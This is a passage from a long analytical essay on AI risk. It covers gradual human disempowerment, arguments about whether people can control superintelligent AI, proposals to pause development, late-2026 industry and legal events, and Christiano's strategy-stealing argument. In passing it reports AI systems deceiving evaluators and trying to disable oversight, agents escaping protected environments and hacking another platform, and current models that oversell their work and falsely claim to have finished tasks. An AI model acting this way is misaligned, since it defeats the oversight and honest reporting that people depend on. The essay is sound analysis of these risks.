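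These numbers deserve little confidence. The rates of decline come from studies of how firms and workers lose skills, such as when a manufacturer outsources a task, and nobody knows whether they apply to governments. More seriously, the bracket in the equation can never exceed 1, so capacity can never grow, although real institutions sometimes rebuild lost expertise, usually after a scandal or a defeat. The equation shows how quickly people would lose the capacity to object if nothing restored it, but the dispute is about whether anything would.

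### Would people notice and stop it?

Duvenaud argues that seeing a disaster coming is often not enough to prevent it, in reply to the objection that people would presumably see a loss this large coming and could agree to stop. Many people saw the First World War coming, and nearly everyone can watch a company grow more bureaucratic without being able to prevent it. Mowshowitz adds that if governments can't agree to pause the development of AI, they will find it much harder to stop everyone from using it. This is less obvious than he suggests, because societies often restrict how people use things that are easy to get. For example, only surgeons may operate, even though anyone can buy a scalpel. But such rules work best within one country, and a country that restricted AI would still face competitors that did not.

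*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people might not notice losing control of culture at all. They can tell when they have lost a job or a vote, but culture shapes the preferences by which they judge culture. If AI gradually changed what people found beautiful or worth defending, they would experience the change as wanting different things. This is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on people complaining. But it goes too far to conclude that nobody could ever detect such a change. People can compare themselves with their grandparents, with old books and with foreigners, and they constantly argue about whether their culture is declining.

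There is now some evidence on whether individuals notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead authors worked at Anthropic, and the team included Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who both co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. The researchers looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or take over actions that ought to express their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. When the researchers compared these ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

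About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Severe cases of the other two kinds were even rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% for software development. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on when to send them. A few later regretted it and told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

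The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found evidence that users had taken on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted in ways that didn't fit their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 other conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year. The researchers did not settle on a cause, because people who leave ratings are not typical users and the mix of people who do may have changed.

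Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowering potential. This was true even when they had apparently come to believe something false, but not when they had acted against their own values, since many of them regretted it. People evidently notice some kinds of harm, but they can miss a false belief because it feels true to them.

That is useful evidence against relying on individual complaints, but much weaker evidence about civilisation. Sharma and colleagues measured whether people saw their situation accurately and acted on their own values, which even a prisoner can do. They suggest a link to the larger argument, which is that people who work with AI will compete with people who work without it before AI competes with people directly. In their view, if those who use AI win while producing work that doesn't reflect their own values, the economy and culture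 will drift. The study did not measure this competition. It also can't detect the kind of handover that matters most to Kulveit and colleagues. A programmer who gives all their coding to Claude and is happy with the result counts as fully empowered, even though this is how an economy would come to need fewer programmers.

### Three reasons for optimism

Aligned AI could advise and represent the people it served. It could warn them that a law would weaken their rights, or negotiate for them faster than they could themselves. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he gives two reasons why it might fail. First, good advice to each person doesn't solve a problem that needs everyone to act together. A maker of educational videos may know that clickbait is bad for viewers, but an honest AI adviser would still have to report that it gets more views. Second, governments and companies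 might keep the most capable AI for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions" that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

Neither reply is decisive. Many agreements fail because they are hard to negotiate and verify, and AI could make both easier. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise mostly pessimistic, thinks that asking an aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work if people haven't already taken irreversible steps. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether ordinary people get capable, loyal AI before they lose the power to insist on it.

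Past automation gives a different reason for reassurance. Machines have taken over human work for more than two centuries, and people have become far richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to work out which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do that too. This is a good reply, because employers still needed people for something in all the happy precedents, so we can't tell from them what would happen if employers did not. But it depends on AI taking over nearly everything, because people would keep some bargaining power if they kept even a modest set of tasks that the economy could not do without.

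Institutions may also outlive the need that created them. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies pay them pensions and politicians court their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it remained one after the oil made it rich. These cases show that Duvenaud's claim doesn't always hold. But neither case resembles a country in which nobody is needed, because pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army.

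An institution can also survive in name only. Duvenaud gives the example of kings, who once held absolute power but became figureheads with very little freedom to act. In an interview that Qureshi published, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, says that today's checks and balances developed over centuries among people who worked at human speed, and she doubts that they will carry over to vast and very fast AI workforces. A court that takes two years to reach a verdict can restrain a ministry that takes one year to draft a policy, but it would have much more trouble with one that drafted a thousand policies a day.

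### Resistance, and the step from erosion to catastrophe

The most developed academic criticism is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, people lose one thing after another without forming a movement to get it back. Past resistance to new technology suggests that people would organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers won rules on the use of AI after striking in 2023. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

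Jedlička also thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely because countries differ. The European Union has strong labour protections, China has tight political control, and the United States has powerful technology companies. He thinks society might also change abruptly before the technology does, which he calls a social singularity. If enough people believed that superhuman AI was about to arrive, their reaction could redirect or stop its development.

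This is a fair criticism of the paper, which says little about revolt except that AI-equipped security forces could suppress it. It makes the argument's predicted outcome less certain, but doesn't remove the pressure towards that outcome. Jedlička himself grants that the machine-breakers had only a short-lived effect, that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order, and that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another. Differences between countries could help, because one might find an arrangement that works and others could copy it. But they could also intensify the competition, if the countries that automated fastest became the strongest.

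Losing influence does not necessarily mean losing everything, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest two ways the first could lead to the second. AI-run firms might bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities, or suppliers might stop making goods for customers with so little to spend. Duvenaud expects a long, pleasant period first, in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy doubles repeatedly. The trouble would come when a basic resource ran short. Letting a hundred people live on an acre might then seem criminally wasteful if the same resources could support millions of virtual minds that seemed more deserving.

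In the interview excerpts that Wiblin posted, Duvenaud admits that this is one of the fuzzier parts of the story, and says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep some small income forever. (Owning capital might secure one.) The argument that humans will go extinct is therefore much weaker than the argument that they will lose influence. But people who lived on such an income, with no say in whether it continued, would already have lost control.

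### How much the argument establishes

Duvenaud puts the probability of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%, where doom means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people survive in some form. His estimate also includes faster disasters, and he thinks the most likely path is partial gradual disempowerment followed by a coup or a failure of alignment that completes it. If he thought that a future full of competing, intelligent and alien beings was a good one, he would lower his estimate to 5% or 10%. So most of his pessimism depends on his view of what would replace humanity, along with his belief that competition usually wins.

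The argument does show that competition pushes people to replace human workers with AI. Wherever AI does a job better and more cheaply, anyone who insists on using a person is at a disadvantage, and no one has to be malicious or foolish for this to happen. This pressure will produce a lasting tendency for humans to lose influence only if AI becomes better at nearly everything institutions need and people fail to agree on limits that hold. The first condition looks increasingly plausible, at least for work done at a computer. The second is a prediction about politics, where the record is mixed. Nobody has shown that resistance would fail everywhere and for good, so the argument doesn't make this outcome nearly certain.

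The argument depends largely on how much income a country would lose by keeping people in charge of its armies, courts and large companies, which nobody has yet measured. Rich countries already give up some output for weekends, safety rules and a ban on child labour, and they have not lost out to countries that do without them. Most countries could afford to lose 2% of national income indefinitely, but few would accept losing 90%, and those that did would soon be too weak to set an example. The loss would presumably grow as AI improved, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

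## The argument that weaker minds cannot stay in charge, and the option of not building stronger ones

People could keep every army, court and company in human hands and still lose control if somebody built an AI system far abler than they were. The argument that this will happen has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will come to exceed human ability by a wide margin.
2. A much less able party cannot reliably direct a much abler one.
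3. Somebody will build such AI, even if many people think it unwise.
4. Humans will therefore lose control.

A single system might be enough, so the argument does not depend on the competitive pressure to delegate that drives gradual disempowerment.

The argument depends on AI being far more capable than humans. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) allows that AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, since the world already more or less manages many clever, strong-willed people. But he doubts that AI would stay at that level for long, because he sees no natural ceiling there, developers and their customers all want something better than their rivals have, and a system that matched its makers at AI research could help to improve itself.

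### Gorillas and ferns

The best-known comparison is with gorillas, and comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people do with forests and mines. Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than they are.

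The gorilla comparison shows that a species can lose control of its future without anyone hating it, since the people who cleared the forests mostly wanted farmland. It is weaker evidence that humans must share the gorillas' fate, because AI developers can try to choose AI's goals, an influence gorillas never had over humans. Russell himself thinks control is possible, and proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

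Aguirre offers two starker comparisons. In one, a chief executive's staff works at a hundred times her speed. In an eight-hour day they do 800 hours of work, or about 20 ordinary working weeks, so a decision she leaves until the next morning comes months late for them. In the other, a fern is put in charge of General Motors. Aguirre says the word "control" would not apply even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants.

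The fern is a misleading example because it has no wishes about cars for the company to carry out. The slow chief executive can state many of her wishes before the day begins, but she can't check how her staff interpret them, so she has to rely on their good faith.

### What the formal results cover

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) and related papers that nobody could fully control a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human at nearly everything. To show what control could mean, he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. The car might brake immediately in the middle of the motorway, pull over at the first safe place, or work out that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop. It might also take the passenger to a gym without being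 told to stop, because they would benefit from the exercise. The passenger decides less as the car relies more on its own judgment, and Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both complete safety and complete control. That may be so, but employers and governments don't have complete control either, and most passengers driven to the rest stop would still say they were in charge.

Yampolskiy also argues that people could not predict a superintelligence, because anyone who could always predict its decisions could make equally good ones and would be just as intelligent. He is right about individual decisions, but control depends more on predicting results. A beginner who can't guess a chess program's next move can still be nearly certain that the program will win.

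Mathematical results about computer programs seem to offer firmer support for the claim that weaker minds cannot stay in charge. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI in 2021. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever harm people. For any program P, one could write a second program that runs P in isolation and then does something harmful if P finishes. The second program would cause harm only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes. This would work for every P, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

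The proof shows that no method can give the right answer for all programs. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, building only programs that can be proved safe, or using a checker that rejects any program it can't settle. Engineers have proved, for example, that the core of one operating system, seL4, meets its specification. The proof also doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies to checkers of any ability and to programs as ordinary as a payroll system, so it can't show that weaker minds are unable to control stronger ones.

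Aguirre appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety as well. He puts it roughly as the rule that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. In its simplest form, where any single response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, the law is:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With 100 possible disturbances and 10 possible responses, even the best controller leaves at least 10 different outcomes. It can't guarantee one exact outcome, but it may succeed if any of the ten is acceptable. The law is therefore a reason to doubt that people could steer a superintelligence in every detail. It doesn't rule out keeping the results within a broad range they can live with, provided that most of what the system might do already falls inside that range.

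Aguirre says that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". He says "approaches" because the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics, and because he hopes that someone might build a general intelligence by quite different methods and prove it safe. Anyone who tried would face a difficulty these theorems don't cover: nobody knows how to specify "this will never harm people", though an engineer might be able to specify "a person can switch this off" precisely.

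Controlling AI is hard in practice, even without a proof that weaker minds cannot control stronger ones. Training produces an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read as a plan, and systems under test have deceived their evaluators and tried to disable oversight. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from supposedly protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's platform. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not discover this until days later. These agents were nowhere near as far above their makers in intelligence as humans are above gorillas. The episode is evidence that companies can lose control of AI through haste and inattention, long before they reach any limit on what weaker minds can control.

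### When the weaker party gives the orders

Less capable people often direct more capable ones. Patients who know little anatomy decide whether a surgeon may operate, voters dismiss finance ministers who know far more economics than they do, and parents set a bedtime for a child who beats them at chess.

They manage this without matching the other person's ability. Voters need no theory of inflation to notice that prices have doubled, and the opposition, which has its own economists, is eager to point it out. When voters dismiss a minister, the police and the civil service obey the new one, so a minister who refused to leave would face the whole state. The owners of a company rely on auditors and courts that are about as able as the managers. Parents control the house and the money, but their authority ends when the child grows up. In each case the abler party is also human, needs sleep,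 and usually feels as most people do about cruelty and death.

Some of this would carry over to AI. People could still see whether a bridge stood up or a drug cured them. They would have more trouble judging results that took fifty years to appear, or an AI that wrote the reports on its own work. Dismissal would carry over less well, because no police force could remove a system that could outplan everyone on Earth. Auditors as able as the AI would have to be AI systems too, so people would need at least some AI they could already trust.

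A baby is a more extreme case than any of these. Two far more capable adults get up for it at three in the morning because they love it, even though it has no power over them. But the baby doesn't decide where the family lives, and it could do nothing if the adults stopped caring.

A much weaker party probably can't compel a much more capable one that wants something else, but it may be able to direct one that wants to take direction. The claim that a weaker party can't direct a more capable one is therefore too strong. Building an AI that wants to take direction from people is the unsolved problem of alignment, and nobody has shown that it can't be solved.

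Aguirre is pessimistic about the companies' plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. He imagines a fern trying to steer General Motors by charming a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on through college graduates and managers up to the chief executive. The company will then do what the fern wants only to the extent that the people at the top happen to care about ferns. The analogy is a good reason not to assume that loyalty passes up the chain by itself. But unlike the first-grader, AI developers can train the next system from scratch, test it a thousand times and start again if they don't like the result, as long as they can still judge the tests.

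### What obeying an ant would involve

Even a perfectly willing AI might not know how to obey. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, assumes that people have already solved the problem of making an AI follow instructions. He then imagines humans who are aligned with ants, in the sense that they do what ants want by the ants' own concepts, and writes seven short memoirs for them. (Katja Grace's ants, which come up later, concern trade.)

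In the opening memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They have never studied disease, because no ant could want them to, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on with their work. In the next memoir, the humans have more freedom, and killing an anteater gives them deep satisfaction. They cover the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies to enjoy spearing them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

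Every obvious remedy gives something up:

- Humans who may study freely, but may act for the ants only in the old ways, identify a deadly fungus and do nothing to stop it.
- Humans who may only give information tell the ants where to find food, but can't explain infection to them.
- Humans who may take only actions that an ant would recognise lead infected ants away from the nest. An antifungal is off-limits.
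- Humans who must leave the Ant Hill unchanged, but may otherwise do as they like, fill planet after planet with laboratories devoted to its defence. The ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would probably like to travel near the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster.

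The ants with the sacred hill have a huge share of the galaxy's resources but no say in how those resources are used. There may be no fact about what the Council's ants would want if they understood relativity, because an ant that did would hardly be an ant any more. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

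Conitzer suggests that aligning an AI this far above humans may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require resolving every problem in philosophy. He adapts the term from computer science, where researchers look for good enough solutions when a problem is too hard to solve exactly. He thinks people might do the same here, perhaps with help from less advanced AI and a long period of reflection, if they can avoid a race.

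The argument assumes that the gap between AI and humans will be as wide as the one between humans and ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will stop not far beyond what a gifted person could just about grasp after a lifetime of study, in which case people could still contribute usefully to decisions. He finds this hard to believe, because humans appeared so recently that it would be odd if they had nearly reached the limit of intelligence, and because quantum physics already strains their understanding.

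But people, unlike ants, know that there are things they don't understand, and can give orders about those things. This difference matters however wide the gap is. People could tell an AI to "do nothing irreversible until you have explained it to us as well as you can". The AI might then have to withhold a cure that nobody could understand, as in the fungus example. Many people would accept that to keep control of the decision, though perhaps fewer would during an epidemic.

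### Where to stop

Aguirre concludes that people should not build superintelligence, or at least not until they know far more. He reads the initials AGI, which usually stand for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a capable chatbot that only answers questions is general but passive. He calls such systems Tool AI and would let companies keep building them. In his view, the danger lies in systems that combine high levels of all three, because they could replace people wholesale.

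Aguirre would begin with computing power, since training the strongest systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce these chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them, so governments could enforce a limit through a handful of firms. He proposes adjustable caps of 10²⁷ calculations for the total that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ calculations per second for running it. When he wrote, in March 2025, no existing system had used as many as 10²⁷ calculations. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault. China and the United States would each have to decide against superintelligence for their own reasons, and then agree on how to verify each other's compliance.

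Caps of this kind become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the strongest AI, the same ability would take about a hundredth of the computation after five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98), so a cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 10²⁵ to have the same effect. Aguirre accepts this and presents the plan as a way to gain time.

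Beren Millidge argues that humans must keep a monopoly on coherent, long-term, directed agency. He has no objection to an AI agent that automates a business process or organises an event, because its goals are short-term and belong to someone else. But he would forbid a population of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially without answering to anybody. He thinks forgoing such systems should sacrifice little, since customers would rather buy an agent that does what they ask. He also expects that some systems will eventually escape human direction whatever the rules are, so his proposal, too, would only delay this.

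Millidge is probably right that few customers want an AI with its own agenda, but many want one that needs less supervision, and companies compete to supply it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI used its September 2026 developer conference to announce products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. An assistant that ran somebody's affairs for years without being asked would still be on the permitted side of Millidge's line, but only as long as it stayed loyal.

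### Why they keep building

Rivalry is the main reason to think somebody will cross any such line. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an online version of one of Aguirre's chapters, lists four ways a race could end. An agreement or an outside force could stop it, one side could win and stop the others, the sides could destroy one another's capacity to race, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre expects every ending except an agreed stop to lead to war or a loss of control.

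Many people who want to build superintelligence first disagree with this argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state or company to build superintelligence could disarm all its opponents at little cost to itself. Its supporters largely agree with those who fear extinction about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree with them about whether the winner could control it.

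Governments and companies race to build superintelligence because they expect to control it. If they came to believe that weaker minds can't direct stronger ones, most of the expected benefit would disappear, and so would much of the reason to think that somebody will build it whatever happens. Aguirre points to the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union realised that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker, and significant arms reductions followed. However, physicists could model nuclear winter without causing one, while the evidence that nobody can control a superintelligence might convince governments only after somebody had built it.

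### The decisions of late 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, but the accord also calls for outside evaluators and mentions possible future laws.

Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that people can change the risk from AI by how they build and govern it, and compares the opposite view to rolling "grim cosmic dice". In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026),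 Amodei says that the time will go mainly into security and alignment and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is about a twentieth of the six weeks, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to develop stronger ones. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later. With the 60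 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for legislation, the delay would be about two months.

These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but the general picture is believable. A company can slow itself down, but a delay that hurts the company can be tiny for the world. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate that agreement.

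On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair competition and on the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". In their complaint, quoted in ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026), they object that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". A victory would bind the five companies but not their foreign rivals.

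The companies may also face legal trouble for slowing down. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) reports that in September four subscribers sued several of the companies, alleging that they had agreed to hold back progress in breach of competition law. If courts accepted that theory, companies that wanted to slow down together would need a government's permission first.

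Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes the same survey for the organisation that ran it. Respondents rated each aim separately, so the survey doesn't show how many would still want a slowdown if China refused to join it. But the results make it hard to argue that companies are racing because the public wants them to. ABC News notes that the Democrats, who stress the need for regulation, won back control of Congress in November, so policy may move closer to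 public opinion.

### A fact, or an expectation about other people

Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which depends on a prediction about what others would do. His other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that it is possible to build it safely, would apply even if he had no rivals. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

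A made-up example shows how much can depend on predictions about others. Suppose a government scores winning the race at 10, a world in which everybody holds back at 5, defeat by a rival at −50, and a general loss of control at −100. Let p be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. If the government is sure that its rival will hold back, it should build only when

10p − 100(1 − p) > 5, or p > 95%

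If a government is sure that its rival will build superintelligence, holding back leads to either defeat or a general loss of control. It should then race at any p above zero, because it might win. At p = 90%, two such governments would both hold back if they trusted each other, and both race if they did not. In a race, each could truthfully say that superintelligence was inevitable, because it would be describing what it expected the other to do.

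In the same example, trust is not enough for a government that is 99% confident of staying in control, because it will race even if its rival has stopped. An agreement will therefore work only if that government comes to see the danger as greater, or if cheating is easy to detect and heavily penalized. Aguirre's chip controls are meant to meet the second condition. They have never been tested at anything like this scale, and he concedes that the record of preventing major powers from developing technologies they strongly want "isn't great".

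The claim that someone will inevitably build stronger minds is more plausible over a long enough period, because a single success is enough to defeat a ban. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century; at 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 90%. But a ban would not need to last forever if researchers used the time to learn how to make a much more capable system that takes direction, or to establish that this is impossible.

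## Whether humans with most of the resources would keep most of the influence

If no ban held and some AI systems that do not share human aims acquired money, computers and factories, people would still own nearly everything else at first. Paul Christiano has set out an argument that people could also keep most of the influence, as long as they had AI of their own that was just as good.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Humans could then expect about 99% of the long-run future to go their way if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence that future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable one that gains them as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence they can put to use once they know what they want.

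The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from an argument in game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means copying it. Suppose the second player at noughts and crosses had a sure way to win. The first player could put a mark anywhere, since an extra mark never hurts, and then use the same method. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the assumption with Christiano at length, suggested that "strategy matching" would be a clearer name.

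### Why 99 groups might each do as well as the AI

In Christiano's argument, humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI. If every group competes as well as the AI does, all 100 competitors are in the same position and each can expect 1% of the influence, so the humans together can expect 99%.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each player in these games chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed prize among the players. The division may depend on facts that nobody knows, but the game is symmetric, so players who swapped actions would also swap winnings. Taylor showed that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize if it knows how its opponents choose their actions. With k = 100, for example,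 a coalition with 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the prize. The coalition splits into k − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing side, and each team independently chooses its actions by the opponents' method. The opponents then do no better on average than any one team, so they can expect at most 1/k of the prize.

The guarantee is weaker for small majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players can be sure of only half the prize, because 60% is less than the two-thirds needed for k = 3. One reader pointed out that Taylor's result can't be improved, since in some games a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players can get no more than half.

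The symmetry argument helps humans only while they are the larger side, because a minority has no comparable guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which everyone picks a number from 1 to k, and those who picked the most popular number share the prize. A majority coalition can draw a number at random and have all its members pick it, while each outsider has a one in k chance of matching them. If k is 1,000, the coalition can expect at least 99.9% of the prize.

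To apply it to the real world, one needs three premises:

- Humans have aligned AI as capable as the unaligned AI.
- Whatever gains influence for the unaligned AI would also gain flexible influence for humans.
- The smaller side has no move that destroys the larger side, or the prize.

Christiano thinks the second premise is most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. The third premise holds by design in Taylor's games, because the prize never shrinks and all players act at the same time.

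Even if all three premises hold, the 99% is an average. It could mean that humans are certain to keep 99% of their influence, or that they have a 99% chance of keeping all of it and a 1% chance of losing all of it. Most people would find the second much worse.

### What a handicap costs

Human groups might not compete quite as well as the AI. As an illustration, suppose each gains only a fraction q of what the AI gains from the same resources. Then:

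human share = 99q ÷ (99q + 1)

At q = 0.1 humans still get about 91% of the influence, and at q = 0.01 they get about 50%. Starting with far more resources makes up for a good deal of incompetence. If the two sides had started with equal resources, humans would get only about 9% at q = 0.1.

In a similar example from Christiano, the AI spends everything on influencing the future while humans spend only a tenth of what they have. It would not be surprising, then, for the AI to end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that the majority might recover some of it, for example by taxing savers. The calculation does not cover handicaps that compound over time, such as slower growth.

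### Unequal technology

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers a failure to align AI the most important. For example, if every clever AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would greatly help people who wanted paperclips and no one else.

Alignment could also work better for some goals than for others. Lukas Finnveden, who sorted Christiano's list into groups, notes that it may be easier to build AI for goals that are easy to check. For example, it is easier to check whether a trading system made money than whether a system is helping people work out what they should want over the next century. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar pattern in existing systems, which oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult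 tasks. If that continued, AI would be least reliable at the work that flexible influence most depends on.

Institutions raise the same problem, since those that chase simple, short-term measures might outcompete the rest. Christiano worries less about this because a company with 10,000 employees is powerful mainly because its workers and shareholders want it to be, and it uses most of its influence to make money for them. Bureaucracies can drift from what anyone wants, but he thinks they are much worse than people at defending themselves.

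Humans may also fail to match a strategy because they can't understand it, or understand it but can't carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go partly by searching a vast number of possible continuations. A human player can know this and still be unable to do it. More detailed knowledge can help, since someone with a rival's source code and data could train the same system without being a good engineer. The essay therefore describes research into the inner workings of AI as a way for humans to learn strategies they could use.

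Christiano wants aligned AI to be corrigible, which roughly means that it helps people stay informed and in control, and lets them correct it. Dai thinks a more fundamental problem is that such an AI, if it mostly serves its user's immediate wishes, may lose to one that plans decades ahead. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A person may see that the program is getting into better positions, but can respond only by handing every move to a program of their own that plays only to win.

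Christiano replied that aligned AI could search for good plans the same way its rival did, without having to watch the rival and copy its moves. Its instructions would be broader than Dai feared, more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than an order to start a car company. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes to argue that the AI was safe and broad ones to argue that it was competitive. Christiano said the narrow version was meant for a step in training, and that the finished AI would be more capable.

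This is a good answer to the worry about copying, but there is still a tension between competing and staying in charge. Someone who tells an AI to gain influence and keep them in control has to rely on the AI's judgment about what keeps them in control, and they can check less of that judgment as the competition becomes faster and stranger.

### Threats and destructive conflict

A minority can make threats that a majority can't usefully copy. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat, since it has far more to lose. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, but says it could be "a big deal". (How unequal parties bargain matters for trade as well.)

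Reckless agents have a related advantage. An AI that does not care whether the world survives can pursue profitable projects that might destroy it. Christiano thinks this matters little, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it on purpose, but he doubts they are rare enough to offset this difference. If he is right, deliberate destruction is the larger worry. Dai pointed out that some people do want everyone dead, for instance to end suffering, and might build AI for that purpose. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

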